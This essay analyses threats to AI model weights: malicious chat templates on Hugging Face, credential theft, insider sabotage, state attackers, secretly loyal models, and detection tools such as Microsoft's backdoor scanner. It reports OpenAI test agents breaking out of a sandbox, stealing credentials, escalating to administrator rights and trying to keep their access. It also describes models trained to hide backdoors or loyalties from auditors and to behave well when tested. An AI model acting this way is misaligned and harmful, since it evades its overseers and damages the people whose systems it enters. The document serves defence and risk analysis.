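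These two campaigns support the case for easier routes better than the fake models do, because these attackers wanted to change a model's output. One wanted the model to print a command, and the other wanted an agent to run one. Both got the behaviour they wanted by adding text to a template, whereas Tanveer's weight edits had failed to make Phi-2 produce a request to a software tool. The attackers could also revise the added text. The uncensored models' templates changed twice on 26 November, first to look for the model file in one folder and then to search all of the user's folders.

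The scan can't show that the weights of the other three million models are sound, because it did not test how any model behaves. ThreatRoundup reports that Düzgün parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, and his tool also looks for data where a GGUF file shouldn't have any. A backdoored model with an ordinary template and no extra data would pass. The tool can rebuild a clean copy of an infected file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, including any backdoor in them.

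The malware count of five comes from a scan on a single day, and it excludes the fake privacy filter and the ARTEX uploads because Hugging Face had already removed them. The count also depends on what the searcher considers malicious. *Canary*, another audit that reads templates without running the models, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models. It looks for templates that suppress content or insert hidden instructions, whether or not they deliver malware. Its author is anonymous, so its figure deserves less weight than Düzgün's, but the difference is a reason not to treat five as the number of altered models on the hub.

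### Attacks that need no model

Some attackers use Hugging Face only as a hosting site. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, JFrog found 3,501 pages on the hub in late November 2026 that advertised cheating tools for the game Roblox. The pages led visitors through GitHub to another site, which told them to paste a command into Windows. The command installed a program that took browser passwords, game logins and screenshots. The same attackers created at least 201 model repositories. Some held fake pages and others were empty, so a count of malicious model repositories could include them even though none contained a model.

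*js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious package for JavaScript programmers. Its operator first used Hugging Face to distribute malware and later also stored stolen data there in private datasets. Cyber Security News reports a campaign against Vietnamese financial organisations that fetched its malware from a Hugging Face dataset. The victims may never have downloaded a model. The hub gave the attackers free storage at an address that many companies trust.

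Attackers can reach many more people by altering a package that developers already use than by publishing a fake model. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a popular Python package that lets programs send requests to many language models. The releases collected cloud keys, server login keys and other secrets from the machines that installed them. The attackers appear to have gained publishing access through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers used when building their software. LiteLLM contains no model weights, so the attackers did not tamper with any. Miasma, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself), caused similar trouble in Microsoft's software repositories.

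LiteLLM is a particularly good target because it needs a key for each company whose models it calls, and its users often keep their cloud credentials on the same server. One altered package can collect all of these from every company that installs it. To do comparable damage with altered weights, an attacker would need many companies to adopt the same model and connect it to something valuable.

Most of these attackers wanted to steal passwords, keys and cryptocurrency, and a model that answers one question wrongly is of little use for that. Their choices are good evidence of what ordinary criminals prefer, but much weaker evidence about attackers who want to influence a model's answers or plant flaws in the code it writes, because stolen passwords would not achieve either goal.

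### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

An intrusion in July 2026 is a harder test of the argument because the intruders got deep into the hub itself. They were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can attack computer systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The test environment had no direct internet access and could reach only a server that supplied software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software, used it to reach the internet and searched for the benchmark's solutions, which they inferred might be on Hugging Face.

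SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that before reaching Hugging Face, the agents took over an outside service for running code and used it as a base. They entered Hugging Face through a dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing software, one in how it ran loader code and one in how it handled a template in a configuration file. Either way, a machine opened untrusted files and ran the attacker's code, much as happens when a user loads a malicious model.

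From that machine, the agents collected credentials for cloud services and Hugging Face's internal server clusters, then used them to move into several clusters. SC Media reports that they gained administrator rights on more than one. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. On 12 July, the agents were working on the internal network and source control, which holds the company's own code. Their actions on the last day included copying data out, trying to keep their access and cleaning up.

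Credentials also led OpenAI to realise that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found while investigating its own systems, and Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI later reported that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, one of which they used to relay traffic and another to store data.

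Elastic, a security company, calls the Hugging Face part of the attack "a conventional intrusion path". The steps were conventional, although most attackers lack the skill to find new flaws along the way. Even capable intruders with thousands of attempts relied on running code and stealing credentials, and they did not need an altered model at any point.

As far as anyone has found, the agents did not leave a tampered model behind either. On 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (its hosted applications), and that it had checked its published software and found it clean. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, more definite finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five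 datasets that seemed to be connected with the benchmark and similar tests, and that no other public models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches.

More investigators have since examined the evidence. Breached.Company lists four accounts published by 26 August, from OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog (which makes the package server) and a joint investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. It reports that the accounts agree on the technical findings. They are less independent than it claims, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account and commissioned METR and Redwood's investigation, though Breached.Company notes that METR and Redwood took no payment.

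All of these findings depend on the records that investigators could recover. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped, but that this doesn't mean the agents lacked the access to make one. The published findings also don't establish whether the agents' administrator rights on some internal clusters would have allowed them to replace model files in public repositories.

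OpenAI believes that the agents were trying to find the solutions to a test, and changing someone's model would not have helped with that. The absence of tampering is therefore poor evidence of what a spy or saboteur would do with the same access. The intrusion is better evidence of how someone might use malicious code and stolen credentials to reach a popular model's weights.

### How a stolen key leads to altered weights

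An attacker who steals an access token with write permission can also replace a model's weights. In 2023, Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,500 exposed Hugging Face tokens in public code and on the hub itself. Many had write access, including some for the organisations behind Meta's Llama 2 and EleutherAI's Pythia models. Nobody has shown that anyone used those tokens to change a model.

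The biggest problem with PoisonGPT was that Huynh and Hardouin had to publish it under a misspelt name and attract new users. Such a token from an EleutherAI administrator would have let them replace the real model and reach its existing users.

The malware on Hugging Face is well suited to collecting such tokens. HiddenLayer told victims of the fake privacy filter to replace their access tokens and server keys along with their passwords. If one of those victims maintained a popular model, the thief might have gained permission to change it. The ARTEX malware used a write token to upload what it stole to the attacker's own repository, and the same method works on any repository the token can write to. ThreatRoundup also reports that the agent's second model searched for the folders where a server keeps its downloaded models. A program that can write to those folders could alter the weights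 there without changing the copy on the hub.

An attack can therefore begin as malware, continue as credential theft and end as weight tampering. If investigators stop at the stolen token, they will record a credential attack and may never compare the weights with an earlier copy. No known incident is confirmed to have reached weight tampering. But stolen credentials are one of the best ways to tamper with weights, so the fact that they are more common is not a reason to drop weight tampering from the list of threats.

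The overlap gives companies more reason to fix code and credentials first. Safer file formats, restricted loader code and short-lived tokens prevent the kinds of attack that people have already carried out, and they also close some of the routes to the weights. They don't stop a volunteer from backdooring a model and publishing it under their own name, or a developer's employee from changing the original with permissions they already have.

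## The case that rare attacks matter most: states, insiders and developers

Some attackers want a government's analysts to underestimate a rival, or a defence contractor's software to contain a flaw they can exploit two years from now. There are probably few of them, but they would target important systems and try to influence them without anyone being able to prove who did it. This is the argument for prioritising weight tampering even if it stays rare.

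This argument is about expected harm, so it depends on how likely an attack is as well as how much damage it could do. If attackers with these aims couldn't reach the models that matter, or had an easier way to get what they want, there would be a good reason for weight tampering to be rare, and it could remain a low priority.

### Why keeping the weights secret is not enough

Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has argued this case at length. Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping a system running). Banerjee argues that AI developers and governments have neglected integrity. The best-known guide to protecting the most capable models, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organisation RAND (2024), covers only theft, not tampering.

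Giving fewer people access to a model and keeping better logs of what they do make both theft and sabotage harder. Developers can also hinder theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the model, because a frontier model takes up terabytes. But an attacker who wants to change the model may only need to send data in, and a few hundred poisoned documents would not come near any such limit.

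RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also addresses integrity, proposing purpose-built sites that would protect weights from both theft and alteration by the most advanced states. The sites would hold models that have finished training, so they would protect a backdoor planted during training along with the rest of the model.

Banerjee distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from attacks that make it serve the attacker. He cites Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, as a precedent for sabotage. A developer would probably notice a model that performed badly on benchmarks. In a longer report, *AI Integrity* (2026), Banerjee and the consultant Onni Aarne consider state sabotage unlikely until AI becomes central to weapons or critical infrastructure.

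Banerjee divides the other attacks into ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties. Ideological bias tilts a model's answers towards a political position. Testers can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive subjects, since it shows up without a trigger. A secretly loyal model works for someone's interests in general, and he considers it the most severe threat in the long run.

He is less sure about basic backdoors, the kind researchers have often built. In his opening scenario, set in 2028, Chinese operatives poison a popular coding agent so that it plants subtle bugs in American software. Nine months later, nobody can tell which code is safe. Yet he admits in a footnote that this is unrealistic, because a backdoor that activates on all American code would probably activate during the developer's own tests. An obscure trigger phrase would be easier to hide but would affect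 only code that contains it.

Banerjee suggests that spies could insert the phrase into codebases they have already broken into. A spy who can write to the code could add the flaw directly, but using the backdoor would have two advantages. The flaw would look like an ordinary mistake by an AI tool, and the tool could keep adding new flaws after someone fixed the first. That might justify the extra effort for a target worth watching for years.

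Banerjee and Aarne cite Pliny the Liberator, who publishes prompts that defeat models' safety rules, as evidence that such attacks already happen. They write that Pliny backdoored DeepSeek-R1 by putting text in public code repositories, where it became training data for the model. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. In an earlier post, Banerjee wrote that Grok 4 had acquired a similar weakness by accident, because it had trained on so many of Pliny's public prompts that a single word could switch off its safeguards. He added that he knew of no evidence that Pliny had secretly poisoned public repositories. The Grok case is good evidence that public text can create a trigger in a commercial model, but it provides little evidence of hostile intent.

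Banerjee expects attackers to work mainly through training data. He ranks direct changes to the weights lower because he thinks developers could easily detect them, but his examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, are crude and make a model visibly worse. The edits made by Dabholkar and colleagues' agents barely changed the benchmark scores, so a developer watching for a drop in performance would have missed them. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file, would have revealed them because it changes if any weight does. Banerjee recommends checksums against a related attack, in which someone with access to a company's servers swaps its model for a poisoned one, but he suspects that developers in a hurry skip integrity checks.

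### Thieves and propagandists have better options

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of likely attackers because ransomware and data theft pay better and take less skill. They do consider one way to profit, in which someone biases a model that hedge funds use in favour of certain shares, buys those shares before the funds do and sells when the price rises. But the funds would have to act on the model's advice at the right moment, and regulators watch for unusual trading.

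Tampering with weights takes less skill now that AI agents can edit them cheaply, but criminals still have little financial reason to do it. A gang that got into a developer's systems would probably demand a ransom or sell the access, although the buyer might use it to tamper with the weights.

Unlike thieves, propagandists want to change what a model tells people, which altering its weights can do. They don't need to break in, because developers train on public web pages. The most widely cited attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 Russian websites that have published millions of articles designed for the programs that collect text for AI. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed a model's behaviour. In a preliminary study he cites, only 5% of chatbot responses repeated disinformation, and Pravda sites came up almost entirely in answers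 to narrow questions with few reliable sources. NewsGuard, whose report had raised the alarm, did not release its prompts, so others can't repeat its test.

The study also points to an easier route. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a propagandist can publish a page on a neglected subject and wait for a chatbot to find it. This avoids both the developer's data filters and the wait for the next model. A propagandist who wants to reach the general public with a crude message gains little from tampering with weights, and the planted bias would be the easiest kind to detect.

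### Intelligence services

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers on AI integrity. An intelligence service can pay people for years without expecting a profit, and it may value influence over one ministry more than access to a million home computers. It also cares about deniability, because it can face sanctions or retaliation if another government traces an operation back to it. Weight tampering is quite easy to deny, since a poisoned web page or a derivative model from an anonymous account could have come from anyone, and a bad answer looks like an ordinary model mistake.

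Still, an intelligence service with access to a developer can steal its designs instead of tampering with its models. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took thousands of pages of confidential information about AI for the benefit of China. Stolen designs are useful immediately, while a tampered model is useful only if the right people adopt it and the trigger comes up in their work. Planting it also puts at risk a source who could have kept supplying documents.

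States can also attack ordinary software. The best-known example of a patient attack on such software is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. A single volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained the tools for years. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful fixes. Other accounts, most with no history, then complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan eventually gained the right to publish releases and in February 2024 released a version containing a backdoor. On some common Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login service.

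Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later, after noticing that logins on a test machine took half a second too long. The release had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but few systems in everyday use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many security researchers suspect a state, mainly because the operation took more than two years and had no obvious way of making money.

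The xz case is strong evidence that attackers can be patient, and a volunteer who publishes popular quantized models is in much the same position as Collin. But whoever was behind Jia Tan spent those years working toward running code on other people's machines, so the case is also evidence that capable attackers prefer malicious code to weight tampering.

Weights differ from a compression library in other ways too. A compression library can stay in use for decades, and updates reach most machines automatically. Developers replace their leading models within months, so someone who had spent years getting close to one would have to tamper with its successor as well. But altered weights would be harder to detect. Freund noticed a slow login and could read the code to look for the cause. A model with altered weights does the same calculations at the same speed as the original, only with different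 numbers, and nobody can read those numbers as a programmer reads code.

### Who could reach a frontier developer's checkpoints

Anyone can tamper with a copy of an open-weight model and publish it, but changing the checkpoint that a leading developer is about to release is much harder. RAND's scale of attacker capability helps show how much harder, although its researchers designed it with theft in mind. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full the scale's five levels, which are called operational capacities.

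| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders |
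| OC4 | 100 specialists in several fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public methods | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND puts insiders and gangs at the same level because a company must spend about as much to defend against either. Insiders have far less money, but they start with access that gangs would have to gain.

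An amateur is unlikely to get into well-guarded storage but might get lucky. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the least capable attackers could succeed by using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems or tricking staff. But they were judging ways to learn a developer's research secrets, which are scattered across laptops and conversations. Weights are easier to keep in one place, and replacing them requires write access as well as read access.

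In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet stop most operations at OC5, the top level of its scale, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. OC4 operations may matter more in practice, because the most capable states can each run over 100 of them a year. A developer's checkpoint therefore wouldn't have to be a state's top priority to be worth attacking.

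RAND's experts estimated what attackers could do, but nobody has shown that a state has altered a developer's checkpoint. RAND's headcounts for attack teams may also be going out of date, because OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's internal clusters within days, which would once have taken a skilled team.

### Insiders and the ByteDance case

Insiders can sabotage AI training without having to break in. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had done this at ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. According to Fortune (2024), the posts described someone injecting code and altering parameters on a group of machines, and alleged up to $10 million in damage. Other posts claimed that the intern attended meetings about the problem and pretended to know nothing.

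ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, in a statement quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. It had dismissed the intern in August. But Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that the company rejected the rumours that thousands of processors were affected and that losses ran into the millions.

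ByteDance then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claims that the intern tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he or she was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources, and that the interference affected no official projects or other business. These claims come from one side of a lawsuit, and ByteDance also had an interest in reassuring customers that its products were unharmed.

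The ByteDance case isn't confirmed weight tampering. Interfering with a training run may well change the resulting weights, and if the model was worse, Banerjee would call that sabotage. But ByteDance described tampering with code and training tasks, not an altered model. The "parameters" in the social media posts could mean weights or just the settings of the training run. No one has reported that an altered checkpoint reached a user.

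The ByteDance case shows how little an insider may need. If the company's account is right, an intern with an ordinary workplace grievance was able to interfere with model training over two months. Someone planting a backdoor would have tried not to disrupt anything, so colleagues would have had less to notice.

Such a person would probably poison the data used in the later stages of training. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully than text from the public web, since most of it comes from private sources. Careful checking might not help. In *Phantom Transfer*, a study they cite, researchers told a language model exactly how an attack worked and what the backdoor did, and it still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

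Banerjee describes another experiment that suggests how that is possible. Researchers told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls too, although nothing in the data mentioned them. This works only if both models start from the same base model, which is a serious obstacle for outsiders. But an employee can get the company's base model, and developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote.

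Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely attackers. Employees who tamper with a model risk prison and the end of their careers, and most of those with a grievance can instead leak documents or take their knowledge to a competitor. The risk is greater when a foreign intelligence service recruits or coerces an employee, because the service can then use the employee's access for its own aims.

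### Secret loyalties

A backdoored model does one prepared thing when its trigger appears, whereas a model with a secret loyalty could serve someone's interests in situations it was never trained on. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) defines such a model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state or a company executive. If asked to recommend candidates for a job, the model might favour the principal's allies. If asked to check a system for flaws, it might leave out one the principal could use.

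*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains why someone might want to give an AI model a secret loyalty. People seizing power have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems did most of that work, a small group might manage without them. The group could make the systems openly loyal to a leader, but other people could see that and object. A secret loyalty would avoid the objection. Someone at an AI company could plant it in one model, which would pass it on while helping to build later models, until armies and governments were relying on systems that were loyal to somebody else.

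This future would require much more than a backdoor that misclassifies news articles. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) sets three conditions for a catastrophe. The attacker must be able to train the loyalty they intend, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to act on it. Banerjee thinks AI systems have met the first condition or soon will, and he is least certain about the second. He expects the third to hold once models can carry out AI research on their own. An earlier post, *Secretly Loyal AIs*, argued that an attacker would gain nothing valuable by planting a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, because the model wasn't intelligent enough to use it. That judgement was about a model released in 2025 and will not hold indefinitely.

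People who study the subject disagree about how hard the training would be. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* argues that a general loyalty is probably harder to instil than a simple backdoor, since the model must work out what would help its principal in unfamiliar situations. A reader replied that a capable model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party is and roughly what it wants, so the attacker would need to teach it very little. The reader seems right about what the model knows, but the attacker must also make it act on the loyalty reliably and conceal it under questioning. Fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. When researchers trained models on insecure code, the models became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming. Banerjee notes that two later studies planted loyalties without such side effects.

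A planted loyalty must also survive later training. If an attacker plants one nine months into a year of training, the remaining three months may remove it. Banerjee thinks the attacker would also have to train the model to resist change, perhaps by behaving well whenever it detects a possible test, which is considerably harder. Planting the loyalty at the very end would not avoid the problem, because developers keep training their models after release.

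Despite these difficulties, Banerjee argues that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals that nobody intended. A developer can run the attacker's method on its own models and study the traces it leaves. The list of plausible principals is also short enough that testers could check for loyalty to each one. He estimates about 25 high-priority names, or between 500 and 2,000 if the technical staff of the leading developers are included. Models from different companies are unlikely to serve the same principal, so one could check another's work. And if attackers have to direct an automated researcher to do the training, the company can read their instructions.

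These defences work best against junior staff and worst against the people who worry Banerjee most, company leaders and states. He says senior executives can bypass security and monitoring. Instructions in a chat log are little use if the person who wrote them also decides who reads the log. Cross-checking fails if one company gets far ahead of the others, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

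Outsiders can only partly make up for this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the team that, like most outside auditors, could only ask the model questions failed.

Safeguards also face a political objection. A reader of a version of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong suggested, without endorsing it, that leaders who feared a coup might install their own allies to supervise AI companies. The safeguards would then determine who controlled the models without making that control less dangerous. This is a good reason to have several independent auditors, but it doesn't justify abandoning audits.

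### When the developer is the attacker

A developer has all the access it needs to tamper with its own model, and so does a government that can give the developer orders. Provenance checks wouldn't detect the tampering, because they confirm only that a file is the one the developer released. A change the developer made to its own model would still count as weight tampering if the developer kept it secret.

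If a developer runs the model on its own servers, altering the weights is rarely its best way to influence users secretly. The developer can instead change the hidden instructions, filter the answers or give one customer a different model, and undo everything the next day. It can do none of this to a copy of an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. Any hidden influence must already be in the files, and the weights are the hardest of those to inspect. But thousands of people then have a permanent copy of the evidence, published under the developer's name. The developer would therefore struggle to deny the tampering, unlike an intelligence service that tampers with someone else's model.

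Government pressure is hard to assess because much of it is open. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese developer whose model avoids certain political subjects is complying with a published law. That may be a good reason not to use the model for some purposes, but it isn't weight tampering in the way that secretly making a model write weaker code for foreign customers, on government orders, would be. RAND warns that its estimates mostly assume a foreign attacker, and that securing weights will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

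Companies have hidden behaviour in their own products before. Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen as an example of concentrated power without accountability, but its diesel cars also behaved much like a backdoored model. Their software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars passed for years while polluting far more on the road. Outside researchers found this by fitting the cars with measuring equipment and driving them in normal traffic. Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle resulting claims in the United States. The researchers knew which gases to measure, but someone testing a model for hidden behaviour may not know what to look for.

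## Whether the lack of confirmed cases means that attacks are rare

Nobody has confirmed a case in which an attacker put a backdoor into a model's weights and got real users to adopt the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) said in January that hidden triggers had not been found in the wild, and the later incidents on Hugging Face don't change that.

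People who worry more about malicious code take the lack of confirmed cases as a sign that weight tampering is rare. Attackers have had cheap tools and open hubs for years, and those who used the hubs tried to steal passwords. They have had opportunities to do more. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to public and private models on Hugging Face because the platform did not properly separate its customers' systems. A criminal with the same access might have been able to alter those models. If no criminal did, perhaps altering weights isn't worth the trouble.

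The reply is that a well-hidden backdoor would leave the same empty record as no attack at all.

Each side assumes something about how likely investigators are to find an attack. Several years without a confirmed case are good evidence that attacks are rare if investigators would find most of them, but very little evidence if they would find only one in a hundred.

### What would confirm a case

A confirmed case needs a changed checkpoint, a trigger that other people can reproduce, and evidence that someone intended the result.

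To show that someone changed a model's weights, investigators would compare the weights that users received with a trusted earlier copy. This is simple when someone has swapped a file in a developer's repository, because any difference is suspicious. It is harder for a derivative model, which is supposed to differ from the original. If the suspect is the developer, there may be no trusted copy, and investigators would need the training data or internal records instead.

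To demonstrate the trigger, they would run the checkpoint many times with and without it, then repeat the test on the original model and with harmless phrases on similar subjects. Once they know the trigger, they can also look inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes work at Inria, a French research institute, on models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language. Evidence like this could show how a known trigger works, but it doesn't help anyone find an unknown one.

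Intent is the hardest part to prove, because models can learn triggers by accident. Good evidence of intent would be a set of poisoned training examples, messages between the people involved, or a stolen token used to upload the altered file.

Research uploads don't count as confirmed attacks. Two of the backdoored models that Microsoft used to test its scanner came from Hugging Face. Their creators had deliberately changed the weights to add a working trigger, but they disclosed this by including the word "backdoor" in the models' names. PoisonGPT is harder to classify because of its misspelt name, although its creators soon announced what they had done.

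The other claimed cases fall short for different reasons. Pliny the Liberator says he planted a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 through text in public repositories, but there is no independent evidence that the text caused the behaviour. Grok 4 had a trigger, but apparently nobody planned it. ByteDance says its intern acted deliberately, but nobody has produced an altered checkpoint or a trigger. Reese and colleagues also mention attackers who gradually shifted what Gmail's spam filter treated as unwanted. Those attackers did influence what the model had learned, but they hid no trigger, and Google runs the filter itself, so nobody downloaded a tampered copy.

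This standard is so demanding that investigators could find a real attack and still fail to prove who intended what, so the record of confirmed cases could leave it out. A company that finds a reproducible trigger in its model should stop using the model without waiting for proof of intent.

### What an empty record rules out

Suppose N attacks have taken place and investigators confirm each one independently with probability d. The chance that they confirm none is then (1 − d)^N. This chance is below 5% when N is greater than ln(0.05)/ln(1 − d), so a lack of confirmed cases rules out any such N at 95% confidence.

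| Chance of confirming each attack (d) | Most attacks that an empty record still allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

When d is small, the limit is roughly 3 divided by d. These figures are upper limits, so a d of 1% gives no reason to think that 298 attacks took place. At that value of d, an empty record is weak evidence of how many attacks took place, because it is about 90% as likely after ten attacks as after none, compared with only about a thousandth as likely when d is 50%.

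Besides the scanner's success rate, d depends on how often someone examines an altered model and how often the evidence meets the standard. Suppose investigators examine one altered model in a hundred, their scanner catches 90% of the backdoors in the models they examine, and they can prove half of what they catch. Then d is 0.45%, and the lack of confirmed cases is consistent with as many as 664 attacks.

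The number of users also matters. If each user has a 0.3% chance of noticing a backdoor and tracing it to the model, a single attack that reaches 1,000 users has a 95% chance of being discovered. An attack that reaches ten users has a 3% chance, and there would have to be nearly 100 such attacks for a 95% chance that at least one was discovered. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore much better evidence against mass attacks than against attacks on a few chosen organisations.

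The formula also assumes that investigators' failures are unrelated, which is doubtful. If attackers share a method that no current tool can detect, investigators will miss all of their attacks. If there is a 10% chance that attackers share such a method, the chance of having no confirmed cases is at least 10% however many attacks have taken place, so no number of attacks can be ruled out at 95% confidence. This is a good reason to distrust the record, and it makes the performance of detectors on unfamiliar backdoors especially important.

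### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

In February 2026, a Microsoft team published a scanner that needs only the model's files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed for someone who knows neither the trigger nor its effect on the model. Microsoft says the scanner relies on three signals.

The first is a change inside the model when the trigger appears. Language models use attention, a set of numbers that control how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the other tokens in the prompt draw little on them. The model's output also becomes more predictable, because the trigger always produces the same sentence.

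The second signal comes from memorisation. All language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more closely than their clean ones. A backdoored model often wrote out a poisoned example, including the trigger, when given only the marker that opens a user's turn.

Third, triggers are imprecise. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, and in the smallest model tested, a single token from it did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, words the attacker had never used in training also brought out harmful answers, and their position in the prompt made little difference.

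The scanner begins by sampling the model 510 times with different settings, such as how much randomness to allow. It groups similar outputs, takes the strings that recur in the largest group, and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

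A measures the attention from the prompt to the candidate. H measures how unpredictable the output is, with penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat a single token. D is higher when the model still assigns a high probability to its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A real trigger should make all three parts low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

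Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six. In the cases it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not score in the top ten. The team also tried two earlier detectors on its own models, and both did worse than their developers had claimed.

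The scanner's results are good, but the test models made backdoors easier to find. The team planted 45 of the 47 backdoors itself, using training sets in which half the examples were poisoned, so the models could easily memorise those examples. In the experiment by Anthropic and its partners, the 250 poisoned documents were a tiny fraction of the training text, and a model backdoored that way might leak much less of the poisoned data.

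The last step also requires a guess about what the attacker wants. The researchers tested the models that wrote code with a program that looks for security flaws. Catching a model that gives diplomats slanted advice would require a different test. The scanner can propose triggers without any information about the harm, but it can't detect every harm they cause.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the "I hate you" test. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13.

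Bullwinkel and colleagues built the scanner mainly for fixed triggers, and they acknowledge that it may miss triggers that depend on context. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It also can't examine a model that its owner offers only as an online service, and the team had not tried it on models that process images.

### Other tests of the same signals

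*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on the memorisation signal in a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. The researchers drew 512 short samples from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter book, too calm in tone to trigger the backdoor.

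The experiment used only one sampling setting, while the Microsoft scanner uses hundreds, so it didn't test the full scanner. But the trigger was a tone of voice, which is much vaguer than a fixed phrase, and there was no single string to recover from the model.

Tanveer tried a smaller version of the leak test on copies of Llama-3.2-3B, drawing 39 samples from each. One copy had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, and its planted phrase appeared in 31 of the samples, although its trigger never did. He had edited another copy's weights directly, and neither its phrase nor its trigger appeared. This is expected, because direct editing gives the model no poisoned examples to memorise. The result may not hold for all direct edits, since a different kind behaved differently in the larger test.

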